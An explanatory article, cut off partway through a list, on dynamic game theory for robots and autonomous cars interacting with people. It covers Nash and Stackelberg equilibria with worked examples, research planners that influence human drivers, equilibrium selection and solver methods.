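# Dynamic game theory for human-robot interaction

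## The basic model: robots and people as players with private costs

A dynamic game is a mathematical model in which several agents act over time in a shared situation, each trying to keep its own cost low. The idea comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Roboticists use it for robots that move among people, such as a car joining a motorway, a delivery robot in a corridor, or an arm that holds one end of a table while a worker holds the other. The robot and the person react to each other, and neither has direct access to the other's goals.

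A car on a motorway slip road has to merge before the slip road ends, and another car is coming up alongside in the main lane. Whether the second driver eases off to leave a gap depends partly on how much of a hurry she is in and partly on whether the merging car looks as if it is coming in anyway. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call merging a classic setting for a two-player game, since each driver's best move depends on the other's. Drivers often exploit this. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who nudges towards the next lane to get the car behind to yield. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the view from the other car, whose driver sees someone trying to squeeze in between her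 and a truck and can brake to make room or speed up early enough to put him off.

### Predicting first, planning second

Most robots use one piece of software to predict where each person or car will be over the next few seconds and another to find a path that avoids those places. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, found this design in nearly every study of robots among people before 2010. Fisac and colleagues call it the "pipeline" approach and identify a weakness: the planner treats the predicted cars as moving obstacles whose motion nothing can change. The design is still common. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, successful current driving planners generate many candidate motions, score them, and use the predictions mostly to reject unsafe ones.

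There is a decent case for the pipeline. It takes little computation, and Distelzweig and colleagues concede that simple rule-based planners handle routine traffic almost perfectly. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, add that treating other people as part of the environment suits a car on the road, which can observe how they move but has no access to their intentions or goals.

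The planner breaks down in crowds. Once the surroundings get complicated enough, it judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that better predictions of where people will walk cannot stop a robot from running out of acceptable paths in a dense crowd. Much of the research at the time aimed at such predictions. Suppose the robot knows exactly which path each person will walk. The cost of a robot path is then its length plus penalties for running into any of those known paths. Each extra person takes up more of the room, so the lowest possible cost can only rise as the crowd grows, and at some density no acceptable path remains. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because the robot has to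 allow for a wider range of positions with every step into the future, and soon the ranges for a dozen pedestrians cover the whole floor.

The crowd density is left unspecified in the argument, but even a sparse crowd is enough if people are awkwardly arranged. When a few people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it has to go all the way around them, even if they would have let it through. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

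"Perfect prediction" here means that the robot knows the pedestrians' paths exactly, but those paths stay the same whatever the robot does. Real pedestrians adjust their paths to each other. In the recordings that Trautman shows, a group walking abreast spreads out when a woman comes the other way, and they open the gap she walks through only after they see her.

Trautman tested this at lunchtime in a Caltech dining hall, over 488 runs. Some runs used a planner that predicted the movements of people and robot jointly, assuming that everyone makes room for everyone else. Others used a planner without that assumption. According to the counts reproduced in Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, 63% of 126 runs without the assumption were unsafe, compared with 19% of 108 runs with it. The gap also appears between runs at similar crowd densities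 (in one middle band, 12 of 16 runs were unsafe without the assumption and 2 of 13 with it), so busier lunch hours do not explain it. At the highest densities, above about 0.8 people per square metre, both planners failed consistently.

This is good evidence for modelling mutual adjustment, but not for game theory specifically, because Trautman's planner assigns no costs to the pedestrians and computes no equilibrium. It uses a joint probability distribution over everyone's paths that gives near-collisions a low probability. He also warns that overcorrecting, by having the robot expect people to give way to whatever it does, would make it "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. Fisac and colleagues report the same aggressiveness in driving planners that treat the human as a pure follower.

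*TASC* (2026) still lists freezing as a basic failure of crowd planners, and *HiCrowd* (2026) includes how often each planner freezes among its benchmark scores. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) reports a related problem. Its planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but the robot ran out of time in 7% of trials in sparse crowds and 59% in dense ones. This differs from freezing because collision-free paths did exist, but the planner's scoring favoured the ones that made little progress.

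Too much caution also causes problems on the road. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the robotaxi company Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that Waymo had worked to make its cars "confidently assertive" because their earlier caution caused disruptions, Futurism reported. Distelzweig and colleagues built a planner that uses its predictions to revise the car's plan and the plan to revise its predictions. It beat the best existing planners by 11% on a set of highly interactive lane changes.

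### State, dynamics and cost

A dynamic game puts the mutual adjustment into the model from the start. It calls every decision-maker a player, human or robot. The state, written x, holds whatever matters for what happens next. In the intersection that Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, use as their running example, that means four numbers per car: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. The robot picks an action u_R and the human an action u_H, here an acceleration and a steering angle each. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and the two actions into the next state:

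x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

Both actions appear on the right-hand side, so neither player settles alone what happens next.

Each player i also has a cost function, the number it tries to make small:

J_i(x, u_R, u_H; θ_i)

The cost adds up over the time steps of the encounter and depends on the other player's actions as well as one's own. The symbol θ_i, the cost parameter, stands for the part of the cost that outsiders do not know. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, give a target position or a weighting factor as examples, and in their intersection scenario θ is how aggressively each car drives. A cost function known to its owner but not to the other players is a private cost. (Many papers have players maximise a reward instead. Flipping the sign turns a reward into a cost.)

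For a realistic case, here is the cost that Jain and colleagues give each of their two drivers, summed over a planning horizon of 15 time steps:

J_i = Σ [ ‖p_i − goal_i‖² + 0.1·‖u_i‖² + 400·max(0, d_min − ‖p_i − p_j‖)³ ]

The double bars mean length, so the first term is the squared distance between the car's position p_i and its goal. With distances in metres, a car 20 metres short of its goal has a cost of 400 for that time step, and a car 19 metres short has a cost of 361. The middle term penalizes effort. Braking at 2 metres per second squared adds only 0.4, so hard braking matters little to these drivers. The last term penalizes closeness, where p_j is the other car's position and d_min is the minimum distance the two cars should keep. This penalty is zero when the cars are at least d_min apart, 0.4 when they are ten centimetres too close, 50 at half a metre too close, and 400 at a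 full metre.

The formula penalises closeness but does not forbid it. When the driver is 20 metres from the goal, moving one metre closer lowers the driver's cost by 39. That is roughly the penalty for being 46 centimetres inside the limit, so the driver would accept that much intrusion to gain the metre. At 5 metres, another metre lowers the cost by only 9, so the driver intrudes less. The model therefore makes drivers more patient as they near their destination, which may not be true of real drivers. Squared distances are popular largely because optimisation software handles them well.

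The two cars have the same closeness penalty but different goals. The other driver's goal is θ in this example, so the robot has to work out whether the oncoming car will go straight or turn left across its path. Jain and colleagues give the robot the remaining numbers, including the 0.1 and the 400, but with a real driver it would have to guess those too.

### Two players at a crossing

A much smaller game is enough to show how such costs produce behaviour. A robot and a pedestrian arrive at a narrow crossing from different sides, and each chooses one number, how hard to press forward. Zero means staying put. Their costs are

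J_R = ½u_R² − u_R(a − c·u_H)

J_H = ½u_H² − u_H(b − c·u_R)

Here a is how hard the robot would press forward if the crossing were empty, and b is the same for the pedestrian, so b serves as θ_H. The number c sets how much each one's pressing hinders the other's progress. Let a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, and suppose the two collide if u_R + u_H exceeds 1.6. If each acts as though alone, then u_R = u_H = 1, so the total is 2 and they collide.

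Hold the pedestrian's choice fixed for a moment. The slope of J_R as the robot varies its own action is u_R − (a − c·u_H). The cost is lowest where that slope is zero, which gives

u_R = a − c·u_H = 1 − 0.5·u_H

The robot's best response, the action that minimises its cost given what the pedestrian does, is u_R = 1 − 0.5·u_H. The pedestrian's is u_H = 1 − 0.5·u_R. If either player increases its action, the other's best response decreases by half as much.

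In some games, a player has one action that is best whatever the other player does. Lin and Tian illustrate merging with a small table in which yielding is better for one vehicle whether the other merges early or late. They note that this is rare in traffic, and it does not happen at this crossing, where each player's best action depends on what the other does.

So look for a pair of actions that are best responses to each other. Putting the pedestrian's formula into the robot's gives

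u_R = 1 − 0.5·(1 − 0.5·u_R) = 0.5 + 0.25·u_R

and therefore u_R = 0.5/0.75 = 0.667. By symmetry u_H is 0.667 as well. The total is 1.333, safely under 1.6. This pair is the Nash equilibrium of the game, a set of strategies from which no player can lower its cost by changing its own strategy alone. (A strategy in general is a plan for the whole encounter; with a single choice to make, it is just that choice.)

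Each player's cost at the equilibrium is −0.222, which is negative because the cost functions omit a constant. The robot's full cost would be ½(u_R − a)² + c·u_R·u_H. The first term penalizes moving at anything other than its preferred pace, and the second adds a penalty that grows when both players press at once. Multiplied out, this equals J_R + ½a². Neither player can change ½a², so omitting it changes no decision and lowers every cost by 0.5. Staying put then costs zero, so a cost of −0.222 is 0.222 better than staying put.

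If the robot instead uses a pipeline, it first predicts that the pedestrian will press 1, as she would at an empty crossing, and then plans around that with u_R = 0.5. The pedestrian sees a hesitant robot and presses 0.75, so the prediction is wrong because the robot acted on it. Jain and colleagues argue more generally that a player cannot predict the others and then optimise, since changing its own plan may change what it ought to have predicted. Here the robot's cost is −0.188, only slightly worse than the −0.222 it could have had. But with a second pedestrian who has the same kind of cost, the robot predicts a press of 1 from each, and its best response is 1 − 0.5·(1 + 1) = 0. It stands still, whereas in the equilibrium of that three-player game everyone moves at 0.5.

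### Partly opposed, partly shared interests

An equilibrium need not be the best the players could do together. If the robot and the single pedestrian both pressed 0.5, both would do better, with a cost of −0.25 each. But either could then press 0.75 and get −0.281, raising the other's cost. A robot and a stranger on foot have no agreement to prevent this, whereas vehicles that can communicate might agree to minimise a combined cost and settle on 0.5. Lin and Tian class such arrangements as cooperative games.

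The crossing is a general-sum game, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. Both want to go through quickly, and neither wants to press against the other. A zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, can fit a car race, but some safety research also applies it to people. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) has the robot plan as if the human were trying to maximise the robot's cost. This is an absurd description of pedestrians, but it makes sense as a way to prepare for the worst case.

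The crossing game models a single step of a real encounter. A moment later, the positions have changed and both players choose again. Robots usually handle this with receding-horizon planning, in which they plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the first step, then look again and make a new plan. When the plan comes from a game, Jain and colleagues explain, each round of calculation produces an equilibrium that contains both a prediction of the other player's actions and the actions the robot should take. Over several steps, it also starts to matter who commits first and what each player can see before choosing.

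### What the robot has to know

All the calculations above assume that the robot knows b = 1 and the pedestrian knows a = 1. This is a game of complete information, in which every player knows every cost. When costs are private, the game has incomplete information, and each player must act on an estimate of the other's θ. Soltanian and Zhang point out that the resulting behaviour may not be an equilibrium of the true game.

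The robot therefore has to model three things correctly: the other player's cost, what that player knows, and how that player decides. It can try to estimate the cost from how the person moves. But the person's behavior also depends on what she believes about the robot. *AToM* (2025) models a human who plans from such a belief, which may differ from the robot's true aims. A pedestrian who thinks the robot is timid will act more assertively, even though her own cost is unchanged. In Soltanian and Zhang's intersection, two cars that each wrongly assume their own aggressiveness is known to the other draw biased conclusions and may collide. The equilibrium above assumes the pedestrian decides by finding the exact minimum of her cost. Fisac and colleagues also allow for noisy rationality, in which people choose lower-cost actions more often, but not always. A mistake in any of the three makes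 the robot's actual cost differ from the cost its model predicted, and *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) proposes that difference as the measure of how much a wrong model matters.

It is hard to tell from a person's actions alone whether they reflect her private costs, her expectations about the robot, or a mistake. Suppose the robot presses 0.667, expects the pedestrian to do the same, and sees her press 0.8. She may be in more of a hurry than the robot thought, with b = 1.133 instead of 1. She may have b = 1 but expect the robot to press only 0.4. Or she may have b = 1, correctly expect 0.667, and have stepped out a little too fast.

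## Who commits first and what each player can see

The crossing game ends after one move. When an encounter lasts longer, a player's best first move also depends on whether the other player will see the result and react to it. Suppose a robot and a worker are carrying a table that has drifted sideways off its line by a distance x. They have two steps to straighten it, and in each step their pushes add up:

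x(t+1) = x(t) + u_R(t) + u_H(t)

After each step, player i incurs a cost of q_i·x² for the remaining drift plus u_i² for its own effort. The robot has q_R = 1 and the worker has q_H = 2, so she minds a given drift twice as much. Each knows the other's cost function. The outcome now depends on whether they can look at the table again between the two pushes.

### A fixed plan or a rule

An open-loop strategy fixes a player's whole sequence of actions at the start, so each player chooses both pushes after seeing only the initial drift x, and treats the other's two pushes as given. Write y for the drift after the first step and z for the drift after the second. The robot's best second push is −z and the worker's is −2z, so z = y − 3z, which makes z a quarter of y. A first push reduces the drift after both steps, so the best first pushes are −(y + z) for the robot and −2(y + z) for the worker.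 Then y = x − 3(y + z), which gives y = 0.211x. In the open-loop Nash equilibrium, the robot therefore starts with −0.263x and the worker with −0.526x.

A feedback strategy is a rule that chooses each action from the current state. Both players now look at the table before the second push, and each knows that the other will look too. This game has to be solved backwards, starting with the second step. From any drift y, that step goes as before: the robot pushes −0.25y, the worker pushes −0.5y, and 0.25y remains. The step costs the robot 0.125y² and the worker 0.375y². A drift of y left after the first step therefore costs the robot 1.125y² in total and the worker 2.375y². With those weights, the robot's first push is −0.250x and the worker's is −0.528x.

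The robot does less under feedback because it expects the worker to correct some of the remaining drift. With fixed plans, her second push is already settled, so an extra centimetre of drift after the first step remains after the second unless the robot removes it. With feedback, she removes half of it, so the robot has less reason to make the effort. Her own reason to hold back is weaker than the robot's because the robot corrects only a quarter of the drift, and she pushes slightly harder to make up for the robot's reduced effort.

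These differences are small, but they grow if something goes wrong. Suppose the drift starts at 1 and somebody bumps the table after the first push, so that 0.5 remains. Players with fixed plans still make the small second pushes they had intended and finish 0.34 off the line, while players with feedback rules finish 0.125 off. *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) notes that open-loop play does not adjust when the state changes. Feedback rules remain in equilibrium from any state the players reach, a requirement that *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic $N$-player differential games* (2026) includes in its definition.

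A robot that replans with open-loop games every fraction of a second would notice the bump, but its first push would still be −0.263x, because every new plan assumes that the other player's future actions will not respond to anything. *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which the two kinds of equilibrium led to very different motion despite constant replanning.

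People and robots often see different things, too. Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, work out equilibria for games in which each player observes only some of the others. Their method treats every player's decision at every time step as a separate optimisation problem, links the problems according to who sees whom, and solves them together. Applied to the table, the idea has an odd consequence. Suppose the worker can look again but the robot cannot, and both know this from the start. Any extra drift is now entirely hers to fix, and the robot pushes least of all. With an initial drift of 1, the three cases compare like this:

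| Who looks again | Robot's first push | Worker's first push | Robot's cost | Worker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (open-loop) | −0.263 | −0.526 | 0.119 | 0.382 |
| Both (feedback) | −0.250 | −0.528 | 0.118 | 0.396 |
| Only the worker | −0.236 | −0.545 | 0.109 | 0.411 |

The robot gets its best result when it cannot react, but the pair do best together when neither player can, because each must then account for all the drift it leaves. These results depend on both players knowing what each can see. Janani S K and colleagues assume this knowledge, but a stranger who meets a robot in a corridor may well not have it.

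Open-loop equilibria are usually easier to compute, so it is useful to know when they are good enough. Chiu and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the two kinds of equilibrium for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which each agent's actions move only itself. This condition holds for cars, but not for agents moving a shared table. The limit depends on how strongly each agent's cost depends on the others' positions. For zero-sum games, *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) cites results showing that both kinds of equilibrium produce the same motion when each exists and is unique. Games between people and robots are rarely zero-sum, so a robot designer cannot count on this.

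### Leading at the crossing

The robot with the blocked view gained because the worker knew she could not rely on it. A player can get a similar advantage by moving first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to an action and a follower best-responds to it. *Nash and Stackelberg solutions to general linear-quadratic two player difference games* (Hämäläinen, 1978) already treated open-loop and feedback versions of both solutions.

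Let the robot lead at the crossing from the previous section. It knows that the pedestrian will answer any u_R with 1 − 0.5·u_R. Putting her answer into the robot's cost gives

J_R = 0.25·u_R² − 0.5·u_R

which is lowest at u_R = 1.0. She presses 0.5. The robot's cost is −0.25, compared with −0.222 at the Nash equilibrium, and hers rises from −0.222 to −0.125.

The total is now 1.5, and the two collide above 1.6. The robot has cut the safety margin from 0.267 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.1, for a gain of 0.028.

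The robot's commitment also works only if she cooperates. If she does not notice it in time and plays her Nash action of 0.667, the total is 1.667 and they touch. If she tries to lead as well, both press 1.0 and the total is 2.0. Two followers would each press 0.5, and both would do better than at the Nash equilibrium.

Another difficulty with leading is that once the pedestrian has settled on 0.5, the robot's best response is to ease off to 0.75. If she suspects this, she has a reason to press harder than 0.5. The robot's commitment therefore has to be visible and hard to reverse, like that of a car already partway into the lane.

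### Planning for the other driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a driving planner on this idea in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, and Sadigh (2017) gives the full derivation in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. Solving the full game took too much computation, people do not seem to work out equilibria in everyday tasks, and it was unclear which equilibrium to choose if there were several. So Sadigh assumed that the human driver knows the car's plan for the next moments and best-responds to it, arguing that a driver can extrapolate well enough over such a short horizon.

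This gives one optimisation inside another. For each plan u_R that the car considers, the inner problem finds the human's cheapest reply, u_H*(u_R). The outer problem looks for the plan that is cheapest for the car once it has taken her reply into account. To improve a plan, the car needs to know how its cost changes when the plan changes a little:

dJ_R/du_R = ∂J_R/∂u_R + (∂J_R/∂u_H)·(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

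The first part is the direct effect. The second, the influence term, is the effect that runs through the human's reaction. Its last factor looks awkward, because u_H* is itself the result of an optimisation. But at her best reply the slope of her cost is zero, and it has to stay zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²J_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²J_H/∂u_H∂u_R

At the crossing, the two second derivatives are 1 and 0.5, so the pedestrian's press falls by 0.5 for each unit the robot adds to its own, as before. At the Nash equilibrium, the direct effect is zero and the influence term is −0.167, so the robot can still lower its cost by pressing harder, which it does until its press reaches 1.0. If the robot leaves out the influence term, it is no longer leading and stays at the Nash equilibrium.

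The car's planner does the same with entire trajectories, using local search and receding-horizon planning. The driver's cost function came from driving recorded in a simulator.

Sadigh and colleagues then changed the car's objective so that it penalised some human behaviour, such as driving fast, and let the planner work out how to influence the driver. The car merged in front of the human to slow her down, straddled two lanes to make her move into the third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get her to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres, and the planner does not model signalling. It chose to back up because doing so would change her behaviour at little penalty to the car.

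Ten licensed drivers tried the system in a two-dimensional driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The baseline car had the same cost function without the extra term. Sadigh reports that people drove more slowly when the car was designed to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001), moved left or right as intended (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001), and went first through the intersection more often (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). The effects were very large, though the drivers did not follow the model's predicted path exactly.

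The study is good evidence that a car can find manoeuvres that change how people drive, but weaker evidence for its model of the person. A driver will brake when a car suddenly appears in front of her, whether or not she anticipated its plan, and many other models would predict the same. Participants also risked nothing by reacting slowly. Sadigh says that the human model would fail in adversarial situations and that the work covers only one human driver at a time.

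*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) sets out the game behind the method and the assumptions that simplify it enough to solve. It also lets the car probe a driver to learn what she is like, which a later section covers. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that gives up a merge when it senses that the other driver is distracted. This is sensible because a distracted driver does not respond to the car's move as a follower should.

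### Leading for half a second at a time

Real drivers cannot know another car's plan several seconds ahead, and they try to influence the other car as well as adapt to it. Fisac and colleagues therefore objected to assuming that the human knows the car's plan that far ahead and fits in with it. Their planner uses a feedback Stackelberg game, in which the car leads only within each half-second step. The human sees the car's current action and responds, then both see the new state and the car acts again.

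Even this limited lead lets the robot shift effort to the worker at the shared table. If the robot leads in each of the two steps, with an initial drift of 1, it starts by pushing only 0.081 and the worker pushes 0.660. The robot's cost falls to 0.081 and the worker's rises to 0.606. A leading robot pushes harder at the crossing and less at the table, in both cases because its plan assumes the human will adapt.

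Fisac and colleagues' planner solves its game backwards, like the feedback game above. Starting at the last step, it goes through every state of the road and every action the car could take there. For each action, it adds up the human's cost for each possible reply, including her later costs from the resulting state. The model assumes the human is noisily rational, so she only tends to choose lower-cost replies. The planner therefore converts her costs into probabilities and uses them to compute the car's expected cost. It stores the car's best action and both players' expected costs for each state, then moves back one step and repeats.

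Doing this for every state takes a lot of computation. Two cars need eight numbers to describe them, and with only 20 values for each number there would be more than 25 billion states. Fisac and colleagues therefore split the planner into two layers. The strategic layer looks five seconds ahead but uses a crude model of the road. The simpler version tracks only the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the robot car's position across the road, which gives about 74,000 states. A richer version adds the human-driven car's position across the road and has about 227,000. The researchers computed the results in advance and stored them in a look-up table.

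The tactical layer steers the car. It uses realistic vehicle dynamics but plans only half a second ahead. It adds the stored long-term cost of wherever the car ends up, so its choice of short movements accounts for the next five seconds. It leaves out the influence term when planning these movements, and instead alternates between the car's best response and the human's until neither plan changes.

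Fisac and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane motorway. In the hard merge, the robot car starts behind the human in the right lane and wants to end up ahead of her in the left one. With only the tactical layer, it overtook her but never merged until the strategic layer was added. In the overtaking test, the car started behind her in the same lane. With the tactical layer alone, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With the simpler strategic layer, it moved right, passed at almost 40 metres per second (5 above its target speed) and moved back. With the richer strategic layer, it first tailgated her to get her to change lanes, and passed on the right only if she stayed put. The planner chose to tailgate because its cost function rewarded being ahead and its game model predicted that pressure might make her move.

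The tactical layer on its own still failed to overtake after Fisac and colleagues extended its horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different steering patterns, changes that made it too slow for real-time use. The longer horizon did not correct its wrong assumption about what the other driver could see. Against a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second, it kept predicting that she would speed up out of its way, then had to brake abruptly.

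They also put the influence term back into the tactical layer. In the hard merge, the car began to move across before it had passed the human, and the two collided. In other situations the term changed nothing. The collision is consistent with the crossing example, where a leader does well only if the follower gives way on time.

A final test varied the inverse temperature, which represents the car's confidence in its model of the human. It sets how strongly the modelled human prefers lower-cost actions. If one action's cost is 2 lower than another's, she chooses it about seven times as often at a value of 1, but less than twice as often at 0.3. The car overtook at a value of 1 but stayed behind below 0.3, because the modelled human was then too unpredictable to pass safely.

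These demonstrations used a few hand-built scenarios, and the "human" was a short-horizon optimiser that correctly predicted the car's next half second. They are good evidence that the assumed information matters, since the planner with the longer horizon failed without it. But they provide little evidence about whether real drivers would have moved over for the tailgating car.

### When both lead, or neither does

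Both planners assume that the car leads, whereas later work tries to infer who leads. Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, observe two agents and estimate during the interaction which one is leading. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) also allows the human and robot to both lead or both follow.

It also changes the follower, who does not know the leader's plan and picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. At the crossing, where each player presses between 0 and 1, she would prepare for a robot that presses 1, so she would press 0.5 whatever the robot does. A leader who knows this is less aggressive and presses only 0.75, because pressing harder would not change what she does. Even if both players acted as such leaders, their presses would total 1.5 and they would get through.

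Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested mismatched roles on physical one-tenth-scale cars, each with a game-theoretic controller. When one car led and the other followed, the leader went first and the follower waited. When both led, they crashed. When both followed, both stopped and neither went through. That last result is worse than the crossing example suggests, where two followers pass each other comfortably. In the crossing example each player chooses only once, but the cars chose again a hundred times a second, and each time the other car was still there to yield to.

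Kataria and colleagues blame noisy sensing for the crash and stress that the two leaders had passed safely in simulation, but the leaders probably crashed there too. They report that the cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other in the simulated run, which is impossible for cars of that size unless they overlap.

A leader still yielded when the expected penalty for a collision was too high, such as when the other car ignored it and kept a constant speed. When the other car approached fast and then braked, the leader took the opening, while cars playing Nash or follower strategies stayed where they were.

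### Two stable ways to pass

Suppose both players have the correct model and neither claims the lead. They can still collide if the game has more than one equilibrium.

The crossing has only one Nash equilibrium because each player reacts mildly to the other. Suppose the crossing is narrower, so that c is 1.5 instead of 0.5, and neither player can press a negative amount. Each player's best response to the other's press u is then 1 − 1.5·u, or zero if that is negative. If the robot presses 1, the pedestrian's best response is 0, and if she presses 0, the robot's best response is 1. So it is a Nash equilibrium for the robot to go and the pedestrian to yield, and so is the reverse. In both, the player who goes has a cost of −0.5 and the player who waits has a cost of 0.

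A third equilibrium, in which both press 0.4 at a cost of −0.08 each, is unstable. If the robot presses slightly more than 0.4, the pedestrian backs off by 1.5 times that increase, and the robot then presses harder still, until one goes and the other waits.

Suppose the robot and the pedestrian both know every cost exactly. If the robot plays its part in the equilibrium where it goes first, and the pedestrian plays hers in the equilibrium where she goes first, both press 1, the total is 2, and they collide. If each instead follows the equilibrium where the other goes first, both wait, and the freezing robot problem returns. Better cost estimates would not help in either case. The costs do not determine which equilibrium to play, because each player prefers the one in which it goes first.

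Stackelberg models are appealing partly because having a leader settles who goes first. A visible difference between the players can also settle it. When the Nash-playing cars of Kataria and colleagues had identical starts, both stopped and stayed stopped. When one started 1.0 metres from the intersection and the other 1.2 metres, they worked out an order. People often rely on customs about which side to pass on, but a robot's cost function may well leave those customs out.

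Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, have the robot work out which equilibrium the people around it are already playing. They first counted the options. Two players whose paths cross had two, with either one going first, and going first was slightly cheaper. Three players had eight. In two of these, everyone swerves round in a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise, and these were the cheapest for all. The other six are the possible orders in which three players can go one after another. (These are local equilibria, meaning that no player gains from a small change of strategy, though a large one might pay.)

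The method starts with 50 random guesses at how everyone might move, and a fast solver finds an equilibrium near each guess. Every tenth of a second, the robot compares people's actual positions with those predicted by each of these candidate equilibria. It gives more weight to candidates that predicted well and merges those that turn out to be the same. It then plays its own part in the most likely one. The players' cost functions stay fixed, so the robot learns only which equilibrium the players are following.

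Across 100 simulated three-player encounters, the robot predicted everyone's paths better than a robot that picked an equilibrium at random. The improvement came in the middle of the ten-second forecast, when the players sort out who goes first. When the robot also took part, matching the others' equilibrium lowered the cost for all three players. The robot's advantage was larger with five players, since a random pick is then less likely to match theirs.

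The random pick is a weak baseline, however, and the simulated people played equilibria of the same game the robot was solving. Peters and colleagues also assume that the humans have already agreed on an equilibrium through cues a robot would miss, and that the robot should adapt to them. This makes sense when a robot joins a group, but a lone pedestrian may be waiting to see what the robot does, in which case there is no agreed equilibrium to discover. The robot also cannot recognise a way of passing that none of its initial guesses led to.

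Speed was also a problem. Updating one candidate took about 2 milliseconds with three players, so 50 updates just fit into a tenth of a second. With five players and 150 candidates, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, and the people would have passed each other by then.

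## Computing an equilibrium while the robot is moving

A robot that replans ten times a second has a tenth of a second to solve each game. Solving the shared-table game took only a few lines of arithmetic, working backwards from the last push. This method, dynamic programming, is exact, but in most games a computer can only carry it out by laying a grid over all the possible states and solving a small game at every grid point.

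The grid grows exponentially with the number of values that describe the joint state. The table needs one value, the drift, so 20 grid points might be enough. Two cars need eight values, and 20 points for each gives the 25 billion states that led Fisac and colleagues to use a cruder model of the road. An intersection example in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) has two cars and a pedestrian, which takes 14 values. That makes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ states, and a computer that handled a billion per second would need 52 years for a single time step.

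Faster solvers avoid the grid by improving one predicted motion at a time, but as a result they find at best a local equilibrium. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) describes this as the common compromise, because finding a full equilibrium is computationally intractable.

### Taking turns

The simplest method is iterated best response. Hold the pedestrian's action fixed and compute the robot's best response, then hold the robot's action fixed and compute hers, and repeat until neither changes. At the crossing, each player's best response is 1 minus half the other's press. If the pedestrian starts at zero, three rounds give:

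| Round | Robot's press | Pedestrian's press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.656 |

The equilibrium value is 0.667 for each agent. The pedestrian's distance from it falls from 0.667 to 0.167, 0.042 and 0.010. It shrinks by a factor of four per round because each round has two replies, and each reply halves the remaining error.

In the narrower crossing, however, where c is 1.5, the order in which the software updates the players determines who gives way. If the robot updates first, it presses 1, the pedestrian's best response is 0, and the calculation stops with the robot going first. If the pedestrian updates first, she goes first. If both start at zero and update simultaneously, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

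On a real robot, each reply is a whole trajectory, so each round requires solving one planning problem per player. The method is appealing largely because ordinary single-agent planning software can do this. The result is usually an open-loop equilibrium, since each player replies to a fixed trajectory. The work per round grows only in proportion to the number of players, but the number of rounds is hard to predict. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) notes that convergence is guaranteed only under very restrictive conditions. The paper's own solver was 4 to 10 times faster on a simple test problem. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite a planner of this type that solved a two-player racing game twice a second.

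### Solving a series of easier games

The shared table needed no grid because each player's future cost was always some multiple of the squared drift. It was enough to keep track of that multiple. Write Z_R and Z_H for the robot's and the worker's cost per unit of squared drift left after a push. Player i then removes a fraction K_i of the drift and a fraction F remains, where

K_i = Z_i / (1 + Z_R + Z_H)

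F = 1 / (1 + Z_R + Z_H)

One step earlier, the multiple is

q_i + K_i² + Z_i·F²

Starting from the last step, where Z_R = 1 and Z_H = 2, this gives 1.125 and 2.375, and the first pushes are 0.250 and 0.528 as before. These are the Riccati equations for the table, and they are coupled because each player's push depends on both multiples. They work for any game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With 14 state values, each multiple becomes a 14-by-14 matrix with 105 distinct entries, which is far fewer values to compute than 10¹⁸ grid points.

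Cars do not have linear dynamics, and penalties for closeness are not quadratic. The iterative linear-quadratic method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore solves a series of approximate games:

1. Simulate everyone's current strategies from the present state to get a trajectory.
2. Replace the dynamics near that trajectory with a linear approximation.
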